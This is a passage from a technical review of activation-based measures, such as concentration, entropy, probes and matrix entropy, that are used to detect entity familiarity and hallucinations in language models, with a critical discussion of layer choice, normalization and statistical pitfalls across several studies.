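Brzezinka compared concentration with semantic entropy, a standard method that uses answers instead of activations. The method is to sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the group sizes. With five samples, the entropy is 0 if all the answers agree and ln 5, about 1.61, if no two do. This requires five generations and a model to group the answers.

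On wrong against correct answers, semantic entropy scored 0.776, 0.829 and 0.872 for the three larger models. (The smallest had no fully correct answers to compare.) Those figures look much better than 0.681, but they cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones. Suppose that every answer about those 84 was wrong. For the 11-billion model, the wrong group then contains 84 unfamiliar athletes and 23 famous ones, and the correct group contains 19 famous ones. A detector that recognized unfamiliar names perfectly and guessed at random among famous ones would score

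$$\frac{84\times1+23\times0.5}{107}\approx0.89,$$

which is higher than 0.872. Concentration, at about 0.97 on unfamiliar names and at chance among famous ones, would score about 0.87. So this comparison doesn't establish that semantic entropy is better at catching errors about famous people.

The follow-up paper *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides a fairer comparison. It covers 1,200 real Polish subjects, spread evenly over ten bands of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model in each of four families, on a subset of 240 real and 80 invented subjects. The columns on wrong answers use real subjects only.

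| Model | Real vs invented, concentration | Wrong vs correct, concentration | Wrong vs correct, first-token entropy | Wrong vs correct, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.746 | 0.675 | 0.661 | 0.805 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.629 | 0.782 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.666 | 0.866 | 0.441 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.657 | 0.262 | 0.355 | 0.761 |

Bielik's result is the most informative. Semantic entropy is ahead by 0.13, while concentration is only slightly better than first-token entropy. Even the 0.675 partly reflects popularity. Bielik-11B answered 6 percent of questions correctly in the least-viewed band and 68 percent in the most-viewed one, so any indicator of fame would predict some of its errors.

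Qwen's 0.866 is based on only seven subjects that the model mostly got right. Gemma's 0.262 is a result of how its answers were graded. Gemma often declined to answer, mainly about unfamiliar people, and the grader usually marked a refusal as correct. Answers about unfamiliar subjects were therefore marked correct more often than answers about familiar ones, which reversed the score.

The first column also shows that concentration separates real from invented subjects less well than the Bielik study's headline suggests. Once the real subjects include ordinary ones, it scores 0.66 to 0.75 instead of 0.95 or more. A trained classifier given only the letters of the name reached 0.786.

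Among real subjects, concentration increases somewhat with fame, at least in models trained heavily on Polish. Its rank correlation with page views was 0.37 to 0.43 in the Bielik models and at most 0.19 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Brzezinka compared two PLLuM models with the Llama and Mistral models they were built from, and found that further training on Polish text raised the correlation by 0.22 and 0.09. This supports the view that the measure reflects how often a subject appeared in a model's training data.

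### Recognizing a name and recalling a fact

Research on how models retrieve facts explains why familiarity can be detectable when correctness is not. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for the difference between known and unknown subjects. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or feature, often matches a recognizable concept.

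"Do I Know This Entity?" tested two Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. At the last token of the name, some features were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. The features that best separated known from unknown subjects did so for all four kinds of subject and appeared in the middle layers.

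These features influence what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused nearly every question. Strengthening the "known" feature made it slightly more likely to answer, and it would then invent a birth date for a nonexistent player. The model normally retrieves facts about a subject through later layers' attention to the subject's name, and the "unknown" feature also reduced that attention.

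Recognition therefore comes before retrieval and helps decide whether it happens, but doesn't check the result. Attention reaches only earlier tokens, so a feature at the end of a name can't depend on anything asked after it. For Lewandowski, the "known" features should be active whether the model then gives a real title or a made-up one.

Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature, at the end of the prompt, that does predict errors. It responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information and separated wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.732. The test questions covered both known and unknown subjects, so familiarity may account for part of that score too.

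Whether a model refuses to describe subjects it doesn't recognize depends on its training. The Bielik models refused only 2 of 2,520 times when asked about athletes, a third of whom don't exist. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B consistently refused to describe 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Concentration separated those 7 from the other 35 famous athletes with an AUROC of 0.955, at a layer that Brzezinka had chosen for a different comparison. Brzezinka also pushed Gemma's activations along a direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar athletes, which raised refusals about famous athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Pushing the opposite way cut refusals about the others from 73 percent to zero.

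### Errors that follow the path of recall

Barack Obama's name appears so often near "Chicago" that a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, so the answer is wrong, but it still draws on something the model learned about him. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such errors resemble correct recall in the model's internal states.

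One study tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the attention paid to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning one that relies on a learned link to the person. They called the other errors unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

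The table shows how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

| Method | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's vectors | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's vector | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

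Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected those errors for their reliance on the name. But the selection didn't use the last token's vector, and the associated errors' vectors at that token also overlap with those of correct answers, while the unassociated errors form a separate cluster. Training results were consistent with this. A Llama model trained to refuse unassociated cases refused 82 percent of new unassociated cases, but one trained to refuse associated cases refused only 33 percent of new associated cases.

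If two groups of vectors had the same distribution, every concentration measure would have the same distribution in both groups. The groups here aren't quite identical, since a probe still reaches 0.69, but a probe can also use which coordinates are active, and concentration measures ignore that. Cheang and colleagues didn't compute concentration, so its failure on associated errors is an inference, though it agrees with Brzezinka's result on famous athletes.

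How much this matters depends on the questions people ask. For roughly the most popular third of people in the data, 52 percent of Llama's answers were correct, 14 percent were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors. Most of the errors were therefore unassociated, the kind a familiarity gate can detect. For the least popular people, associated errors made up only 1 percent of answers. A familiarity gate would catch most mistakes about obscure people but miss a substantial share of those about famous people.

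### Probes and neurons that predict errors

Some internal signals predict correctness better than this account suggests. In the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model, a probe separated right from wrong answers about famous athletes with an AUROC of 0.929, but Brzezinka treats the result as only suggestive because just nine answers were wrong.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) provide firmer evidence in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They trained probes on four models' answers to medical questions, using the gate outputs at the last prompt token, the same vector from which Brzezinka computed concentration. The probes predicted wrong answers with AUROCs from 0.767 to 0.863, so this vector can contain information about a coming error.

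They also tried each unit's contribution to the residual stream, which rescaling does not affect. The results differed by no more than 0.003 almost everywhere, so the choice hardly matters for a probe.

The signal was spread across many units. Probes that used 500 randomly chosen units of a layer scored between 0.763 and 0.859, better than probes on the whole layer. Selecting units carefully helped only in sets smaller than about 50. A signal can be spread out in this way without the activity itself becoming more diffuse when an answer is wrong. If half of the informative units rise before an error and the other half fall by as much, a probe can combine the evidence with positive and negative weights while the entropy of the layer stays the same.

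Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that hallucination-associated neurons make up less than 0.1 percent of a model's hidden units. They measured each unit's contribution while the model answered general-knowledge questions, then fitted a classifier that sets most weights to zero. The classifier identified wrong answers with 70 to 84 percent accuracy on TriviaQA, the benchmark used for training, compared with 56 to 68 percent for the same number of random units. Accuracy was 66 to 76 percent on biomedical questions and ranged from 43 percent, in Llama-3.1-8B, to 97 percent on questions about invented things.

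The two results conflict less than they appear to. Gao and colleagues selected about nine of some 459,000 units in Llama-3.1-8B, and Vankadaru and colleagues also found that selection helps for sets that small. Gao and colleagues also report that amplifying their units makes models more willing to accept false premises and harmful requests, so the units may reflect a general tendency to comply more than an error in a particular fact.

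Neither pattern is likely to change concentration much. Nine units can't noticeably change the energy shares of a whole network unless they are extreme, and the effects of hundreds of units, some rising and some falling, may cancel out.

### Which way the reading moves

Anyone using the Bielik result needs to know whether an invented name makes activity more or less concentrated. The AUROCs don't measure direction, so a score of 0.97 is consistent with either.

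In the paper's discussion, Brzezinka describes delocalized activity as the signature of a missing entity and recommends sending prompts with high dispersion to a search or a refusal. On this reading, unfamiliar names produce low IPR and high activation entropy. That agrees with the physical analogy behind the study, but we can't confirm it for every layer in the table without signed values. The follow-up also hides the raw direction, because it orients every score so that higher means more familiar. Running the released code without that step would show the raw direction. Until then, anyone who sets up such a detector needs some names already known to be familiar or unfamiliar to determine the sign.

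Brzezinka's result appears to be the reverse of Jin and colleagues', who found more concentrated last hidden states for harder and less familiar inputs. But the two results concern different vectors, and one mechanism might produce both. When a model recognizes a name, its middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, which could strongly activate a selective set of MLP units. Without recognition, those units would stay inactive and activity in the layer would look more even. The retrieved information also enters the residual stream. Cheang and colleagues found that without it, the last token's vectors remain similar across prompts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 at layer 25, compared with 0.2 for correct answers. If the component shared by all prompts lies in a few large coordinates, a vector containing little else will look concentrated.

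This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test by computing both readings on the same famous and invented names. Until someone tests it, a rule such as "diffuse activity means an unfamiliar subject" should not be carried over from MLP activations to the last hidden state.

### Changing the prompt but not the question

The studies so far compare different questions, which differ in many ways besides familiarity. In the RIDE experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept each question the same and changed only the text before it. They used about 200 questions from each of three areas (mathematics, strict formatting and common sense) and compared five versions of each prompt: no prefix, a tag naming the right area, a tag naming a wrong area, a tag containing a meaningless string, and an instruction that called the model an expert.

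The experiment tested the common assumption that pointing a model towards a speciality makes its internal activity sparser and its output more certain. Expert instructions instead made the activity less sparse, lowering Hoyer sparsity in the early and middle layers. Correct tags did the same to a lesser degree. The meaningless tag changed almost nothing, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the shift. In the late layers the effect was close to zero.

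The drop is small compared with the 0.04 rise that Jin and colleagues saw when context contradicted a model's knowledge. It is still a problem for a fixed threshold, because adding a sentence of the kind that many applications put before every prompt changed the reading even though the question and the model's knowledge stayed the same.

To measure stability, Zhang and colleagues sampled several answers and calculated the entropy of the output probabilities and how much the answers differed in meaning. In Qwen3-8B, more even activity was weakly linked to lower entropy, accounting for only 4 to 9 percent of the variance. The link with differences in meaning was weaker still, and Llama and Mistral showed almost no link with either measure.

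Even a stronger link would not have shown whether the answers were right, because a model can repeat the same invented championship five times. As the Bielik models grew from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, their average semantic entropy on famous athletes fell from 0.91 to 0.26, but the largest model still gave fully correct answers about fewer than half of the athletes.

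## How readings change with the layer

The same concentration measure can rise with problem difficulty in one layer of a network and fall in another. Jin and colleagues found this reversal between two layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the DeepMath problems. The table shows the correlations with difficulty for those layers and for the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter model.

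| Model and layer | Top-10% energy | Vector effective rank | Average absolute activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, layer 8 | −0.089 | 0.052 | 0.027 |
| 1.5B, last layer | 0.271 | −0.135 | −0.384 |
| 3B, last layer | 0.130 | −0.126 | −0.076 |

The correlations for all three measures change sign between layer 8 and the last layer. The effect at layer 8 is tiny, with a correlation of −0.089 explaining less than 1 percent of the variance, but applying the last-layer rule there would be slightly worse than guessing. Jin and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are no use for tracking difficulty. But these correlations cover only two layers, so they don't show where the sign changes or whether another middle layer carries a usable signal.

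To study long contexts, Jin and colleagues gave models 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background text and took readings at every layer. In two Qwen2.5 models and a small Llama model, readings in the middle layers hardly changed with text length, while those at the end of the network spread apart.

### Running sums and fresh units

The residual stream is a running sum, so a reading at any layer covers everything written up to that point, and each layer's contribution depends on how much it adds. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that the vectors of ordinary tokens start to lengthen about halfway through the network and grow sharply towards the end. If a vector has length 10 in the middle and 100 at the end, and everything added in between is at right angles to it, only 1 percent of the final energy (squared length) was present at the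 middle. A reading at layer 8 and a reading at the last layer can have opposite signs because they measure almost entirely different content.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the output matrix to intermediate vectors and found that the predicted next tokens improved little in the early layers and, in several models, improved most near the end. A last-layer reading may therefore reflect what kind of token comes next as much as how hard the question is.

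Each MLP layer computes its own hidden units instead of adding to those of the previous layer, so unit 5 of layer 20 does not correspond to unit 5 of layer 21. Readings from MLP units can therefore jump between neighbouring layers even when the residual stream changes little.

Some differences with depth don't depend on the choice of coordinates. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) estimated how many features from a learned dictionary are needed to rebuild each activation vector in four small BERT models. The number was lowest at the embeddings, rose with depth, then fell in the last layers. Rotating the activations would rotate the dictionary too and leave these counts unchanged. BERT fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so the pattern may not hold for chatbots.

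### Before or after the final RMSNorm

An effect confined to the last layer could come partly from the normalization that follows it. The final RMSNorm applies the same gains for every prompt, but these gains can make two equally concentrated vectors differ in concentration if different coordinates are active. For example, the vectors (2, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 2) are equally concentrated. Gains of 4, 1, 1 and 1 turn them into (8, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 1, 2), so the largest coordinate holds 96 percent of the energy in the first and 73 percent in the second.

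Jin and colleagues don't state whether they read the last hidden state before or after this step. For the models they trained on artificial facts, their figures strongly suggest that they read it after. The hidden states in these models have 512, 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates, and dividing the published sums of absolute values by those numbers gives averages of about 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79. In roughly Gaussian vectors like these, the average absolute value is about 0.80 times the root mean square, so the root mean square must be close to 1 at all three sizes. RMSNorm produces this value when its gains have stayed near 1, their usual starting value. Without normalization, there would be no reason to expect the same root mean square in every model.

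RMSNorm would also cancel the shrinkage of the whole vector on which their proof relies.

For the Qwen and Llama models, the figures don't show whether the last-layer vectors were normalized, because a trained model's gains can have any size. The paper's equations multiply the last hidden state directly by the output matrix, which is consistent with a normalized vector, and the Transformers library returns a normalized vector by default. With that default, the gains would affect the last-layer correlations but not those at layer 8. The paper's released code should show whether the vectors were normalized. Dividing each coordinate of the saved last-layer vectors by its gain and recomputing the correlations would test the gains' effect directly.

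The gains are unlikely to fully explain the divergence if it begins before the last layer. The paper is inconsistent about where it begins. The main text places the shift only in the final layer, but the captions of the layer-by-layer plots refer to the final layers, in the plural.

### Low matrix entropy in the middle layers

Matrix entropy, which describes the vectors of many tokens together, has its own pattern across layers. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, computed it at every layer for three kinds of model given Wikipedia text. In Pythia, a transformer that predicts the next token, it dropped steeply in the middle layers and then recovered. In BERT, it stayed high throughout. In Mamba, which processes text without attention, it varied less. Among Pythia models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the drop was deeper in the larger ones.

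A natural interpretation is that the middle layers discard detail and keep the gist. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a more mechanical cause, the massive activations on the first token of the text. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest eigenvalue of the similarity matrix is at least as large as the total energy of the tokens along any single direction. Along the first token's own direction, that energy is $M+\alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the other tokens' energy that lies in this direction. The largest eigenvalue's share of the total is therefore at least

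$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

When $M$ is much larger than $R$, this share is close to 1 regardless of the other tokens, so matrix entropy is close to 0.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose vectors are all at right angles to one another. The first vector has length 1,000, and the other 99 have length 10. The first token accounts for 99 percent of the energy, and matrix entropy is 0.10. If the other 99 tokens then collapse onto a single shared vector, matrix entropy falls only to 0.055. Without the first token, the same collapse would lower matrix entropy from 4.6 to 0.

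The experimental results match the algebra. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models on about 7,500 school mathematics problems. In most of the models, the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers, and entropy fell in the same layers. On average across models, the layer-to-layer changes in vector size and entropy had a correlation of −0.9. When they deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, matrix entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02.

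Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and entropy recovers fully only when all of them are removed. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is long from the start, and the imbalance arises because the other tokens' vectors shrink. Near the end of all these models, the ordinary tokens' vectors catch up in length, so the imbalance disappears and entropy rises again.

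Skean and colleagues' measurements of entropy after each step within a layer fit this explanation. The outputs of the attention and MLP steps often showed only mild compression, and entropy dropped steeply once the model had added them to the residual stream. A massive activation persists in that stream after one layer has written it. Matrix entropy can therefore be high in the MLP's output at a depth where it is very low in the residual stream.

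The main problem for a reliability indicator is that the drop happens at the same layer for every input, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M. A low value in a middle layer is therefore normal and doesn't indicate a problem with the question. Removing the first token before computing matrix entropy would remove most of this constant effect. This matters most in models like Llama 3 8B, where the first token's vector is very long in nearly every layer. Yeats and colleagues tested matrix entropy as a hallucination detector on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative, so their results may depend heavily on whether they included that token.

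An unusual prompt can change the entropy, but which layers change depends on what is unusual about it. Skean and colleagues found that in Pythia 410M, repeating tokens lowered matrix entropy mainly in the middle layers, while replacing tokens with random ones raised it mainly in the first few. A monitor that measures only one layer could miss one of these changes.

Low matrix entropy doesn't mean that the model has lost information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear probes on multiple-choice questions and found that accuracy peaked between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the network, where entropy is lowest. Skean and colleagues likewise found that vectors from the middle layers scored 2 to 16 points higher than those from the last layer on tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy and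 performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in Llama 3 8B. The correlation appears to be across layers, so it would help in choosing a layer to extract features from, but it doesn't show that the model is more likely to answer a question correctly when that question has low entropy.

### Useful depths in the Bielik models

Brzezinka scored both concentration measures at every layer for the contrast between famous and invented athletes. The table shows where each measure did best. Relative depth is the layer's number divided by that of the deepest layer, so it runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

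| Model | Best layer for activation entropy | Relative depth | Best layer for IPR | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 22 | 0.71 | 22 | 0.71 |
| 4.5B | 36 | 0.61 | 50 | 0.85 |
| 7B | 26 | 0.67 | 17 | 0.44 |
| 11B | 35 | 0.71 | 35 | 0.71 |

The best layers for entropy are at similar depths across models, while those for IPR are scattered. Brzezinka defined a model's useful band as the layers whose AUROC was at least 90 percent of that model's maximum. For activation entropy, the bands of all four models overlap between relative depths of 0.48 and 0.77. For IPR, no depth falls within all four bands.

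This criterion slightly favours entropy. In the 11-billion-parameter model, entropy peaks at 0.896, so a layer counts if it reaches 0.81, whereas for IPR it must reach 0.87. Using the same fixed cut-off for both measures would be fairer and might narrow entropy's shared band.

Neighbouring layers also alternate between separating the groups well and barely separating them, so a layer inside the band can still be a poor choice. The linear probe, by contrast, reaches nearly its full accuracy about 20 percent of the way through each model and mostly stays there.

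Part of this contrast may come from where Brzezinka took the readings. The probe used the residual stream, which carries information forward from layer to layer, while the concentration measures used the MLP's gate outputs, which each layer computes afresh. Once an early layer has added the information that a name is familiar to the stream, a probe can find it at every later layer. Concentration changes only in layers where many units respond to that information or some respond strongly. Running the probe on the gate outputs of the same layers would show how much of the difference comes from where the readings were taken.

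### Choosing the best layer afterwards

When readings vary this much between layers, reporting the best one inflates the result. With 42 famous and 42 invented athletes, a score unrelated to fame has an AUROC with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.063. At one layer chosen in advance, its AUROC will be above 0.62 or below 0.38 by chance about 5 percent of the time.

The smallest Bielik model has 32 layers, and two measures at each layer make 64 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the best of them would exceed 0.71 by chance in 5 percent of cases. Brzezinka's shuffled-label test accounts for the correlation between readings from the same model by picking the best layer and measure again after every shuffle. In this test, the 5 percent level, or floor, was 0.70 to 0.715 across the four models. For the probe, it was 0.72 to 0.74. Shuffling the labels only once gave 0.62 to 0.64, which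 makes a chance result look better than it is.

A floor shows whether a signal exists but not how large it would be on new cases. To estimate that, Brzezinka split the athletes at random into two halves, chose the layer and measure on one half, and calculated the AUROC on the other. The table gives the averages over 200 such splits.

| Model | Best layer chosen on all 84 athletes | Chosen on one half, tested on the other | Floor from shuffled labels |
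|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.701 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.713 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.705 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.709 |

Choosing the layer afterwards added less than 0.02, so the familiarity result doesn't depend on it. A less stable measure loses more without that choice. In the 11-billion-parameter model, activation entropy alone fell from 0.896 to 0.836, while IPR stayed at 0.972.

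The correction matters far more for weak signals, such as the scores of around 0.7 for right against wrong answers about famous athletes.

Splitting the data also does not correct for every choice. Brzezinka kept the same favourable clipping quantile in every split, and both halves used the same wording and came from the same list of athletes. The held-out scores therefore estimate performance on more athletes of the same kind, and a layer chosen this way may not be the best for other subjects.

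### Fixing the layer in advance

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to use a concentration measure without choosing the layer after seeing the results.

1. Specify the vector completely before looking at any scores. This includes the component, the token position, the clipping quantile and, for the last hidden state, whether the reading comes before or after the final RMSNorm.
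2. Take a range of depths from earlier work on the same measure and component. For activation entropy on gate outputs, 0.48 to 0.77 is a reasonable start. In a 40-layer model with layers numbered from 0, that means layers 19 to 30. IPR has no comparable range, so its layer has to come from labelled cases.
3. Split the labelled cases into two halves. On the first half, determine for each layer in the range whether a high reading means familiar or unfamiliar, and discard layers that barely separate the groups.
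4. Either keep the best remaining layer or convert the remaining layers to z-scores, give them the same direction, and average them. Averaging should be less sensitive to the alternation between neighbours, though Brzezinka scored layers only one at a time.
5. Write down the layers, direction and threshold, then run the second half once. With 21 cases in each group and the direction already fixed, chance exceeds an AUROC of about 0.65 in 5 percent of tests. A second half with different subjects and different wording makes a harder and more useful test.
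6. Repeat the procedure after any further training. Skean and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 with a version trained further on mathematics and step-by-step solutions, and the second had higher matrix entropy that varied less between prompts. A threshold set on the original model could misjudge ordinary prompts in the retrained one.

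## How readings change with the number of tokens

A 50-token prompt produces 50 vectors at every layer, so choosing a layer doesn't by itself give one number per prompt. Brzezinka used only the vector at the last prompt token, as did Jin and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues scored every prompt token separately and averaged the scores over tokens and groups of layers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a comparison of 22 hallucination detectors, averaged the vectors over the answer's tokens and gave the average to a classifier. *D-Score* (2026) keeps all the vectors as a matrix, counts the singular values close to the largest one, and treats a high count as a warning sign.

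### Averaging scores or averaging vectors

Two invented texts of two tokens each, with two coordinates per token, show how much the choice matters.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| IPR of the last token | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two tokens' IPRs | 1 | 0.5 |
| IPR of the average vector | 0.5 | 1 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |

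In text A, each token's vector is concentrated in a different coordinate, so their average is even. Both token vectors in text B are even, but their second coordinates cancel, which leaves a concentrated average. Matrix entropy is the same for both texts because they differ only in overall scale and choice of axes.

Averaging vectors also makes the result depend on length. Suppose every coordinate of every token is drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero and a kurtosis of 33. The average of $n$ tokens then has a kurtosis of about $3+30/n$, which is 6 for ten tokens and 3.3 for a hundred. Real tokens are not independent, and averaging preserves what they share, so the average vector of a long text mostly shows the pattern common to all its tokens, such as a constant outlier.

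Averaging scores avoids this drift, but a massive activation on the first token affects the average more in a short text. If the first token has a Top-10% energy of 1.00 and every other token 0.45, the average is 0.56 for five tokens and 0.46 for fifty. Zhang and colleagues' meaningless tag is a useful check on this effect because it lengthened the prompt but hardly changed the reading. Averages can also hide a local problem. *CLAWS* (2025) notes that averaging the entropy of the output probabilities over a whole response can hide a short hallucination. If 3 of 60 tokens score 0.10 higher than usual, the average rises by 0.005.

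D-Score has a different weakness if its matrix includes a massive first token. In the earlier example for matrix entropy, the first vector has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10, so the largest singular value is at least 1,000 and the others are at most about 100. The count would then be 1 for nearly any text, unless the tolerance were very loose.

### Limits set by the token count

A matrix of $m$ token vectors has at most $m$ non-zero eigenvalues. Let $w_k$ be their shares of the total. The logarithm is a concave function, so a weighted average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the weighted average:

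$$\sum_k w_k\log\frac1{w_k}\;\le\;\log\sum_k w_k\cdot\frac1{w_k}\;\le\;\log m.$$

Like matrix entropy, attention entropy has an upper limit that depends on the number of tokens. Attention entropy is the entropy of the weights that an attention head gives to the current token and earlier ones. A token at position $t$ can attend to $t$ tokens, so its attention entropy is at most $\log t$, which is 4.61 at position 100 and 5.30 at position 200. The limit for the average over all $T$ positions of a text is $\log(T!)/T$, or roughly $\log T-1$ for long texts.

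Dividing entropy by its limit puts every text on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't make texts of different lengths comparable. It removes the effect of length for heads that spread their attention evenly over the whole context, whose raw entropy grows with length while the divided value stays at 1. For heads that pick out a fixed number of tokens, division introduces a length effect. A head that always divides its attention equally among four tokens has an entropy of 1.39 at any length, but its divided value is 0.67 with 8 tokens of context, 0.33 with 64 and 0.22 with 512.

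Brzezinka tested attention entropy with and without length normalization on prompts about famous and invented athletes. Normalizing lowered the AUROC from 0.991 to 0.923 in the 4.5-billion-parameter model but raised it from 0.879 to 0.893 in the smallest one. Those two models share a tokenizer and received prompts of identical length, so losing a length cue does not by itself explain the drop. The AUROC rose from 0.839 to 0.874 in the 7-billion-parameter model and barely changed in the largest.

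### Units that are active somewhere in the text

The number of hidden units that a text activates at least once depends even more directly on the text's length. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) reports counts of non-zero units in a small six-layer model with 32,768 hidden units per layer.

| Layer | Active for one token | Active somewhere in 512 tokens | Active somewhere in 8,192 tokens |
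|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 5 (last) | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

A single token activates fewer units in the last layer than in the first. But a batch of 8,192 tokens activates seven times as many in the last layer as in the first, because different tokens activate different units in the last layer and largely the same ones in the first. Tokens still share many units in the last layer. If each token activated a random 3 percent of that layer's units, 29 tokens would be enough to activate 58 percent, but it took 512.

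Two prompts can therefore have very different counts just because one is longer, and a researcher comparing layers can reverse their ranking by changing how many tokens to pool.

### Errors in multiplication, dates and counting

Yeats and colleagues ran the most thorough test of what scores on the token matrix respond to. Besides matrix entropy, they examined two scores from LLM-Check, a hallucination detector that Sriramanan and colleagues published in 2024. LLM-Check's hidden score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the similarity matrix $G$:

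$$\text{HS}=\frac1m\log\det G=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log\lambda_i.$$

LLM-Check's hidden score measures the volume that the token vectors span, on a logarithmic scale and per token. Doubling every vector raises the score by $\log4$, whereas matrix entropy does not depend on scale. LLM-Check's attention score is the average logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself. Neither score requires labels to compute, but using one may require them. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) followed LLM-Check's procedure and picked the layer and threshold for the hidden score on a labelled validation set.

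In this experiment, Llama 3.1 8B read answers built from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438". Adding a number to the correct answer made a factual error, and larger numbers made more severe errors. The table gives the AUROCs for the largest errors, each at its best layer.

| Subject | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
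| Historical dates | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Word counts | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three pooled | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The hidden score is nearly useless once the subjects are pooled. On word counts it was already close to chance, but pooling does further damage, and simple arithmetic accounts for how much. Suppose the three subjects are equally common and their scores don't overlap at all. A third of all pairs of wrong and right answers then come from the same subject, and the hidden score ranks these correctly 71 percent of the time, the average of its three separate AUROCs. For pairs from different subjects, the ranking depends only on which subject scores higher, so it is right half the time. The pooled AUROC should be

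$$\tfrac13\times0.71+\tfrac23\times0.5\approx0.57.$$

The same calculation gives 0.56 for matrix entropy and 0.58 for the attention score. The match is only rough evidence because the best layer differs between subjects, but it fits Yeats and colleagues' explanation that scores vary far more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. A chatbot that applied one threshold to all questions would mostly sort them by subject.

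To correct for this, they compared each response with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the response, scored all six variants, and expressed the original's score in standard deviations from the variants' mean. For the smallest errors, with subjects pooled, this raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score, from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

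That is more than removing topic differences could achieve. Within single subjects, the hidden score's AUROCs for the smallest errors were 0.88, 0.66 and 0.51, so completely removing the differences between subjects should give about 0.68. The variants also cancel differences between questions on the same subject, including most differences in length. The normalized score measures whether the model's internal state favours this number over nearby ones.

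The result is promising for numerical answers, but the method needs seven passes through the model instead of one, and a user must locate the answer and know how to alter it. If a wrong answer is off by 1, 2 or 5, one of the variants is the correct answer, which may help. The choice of variants is less obvious for a sentence that credits a footballer with a championship.

### Repeated and shortened answers

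The hidden score and matrix entropy moved in opposite directions for incoherent responses, which repeat the answer with different numbers, and for incomplete responses, which end early. With subjects pooled, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.03 for incoherent responses and 0.83 for incomplete ones, while matrix entropy had AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.39. The AUROC of 0.03 means that incoherent responses nearly always had lower hidden scores than the others.

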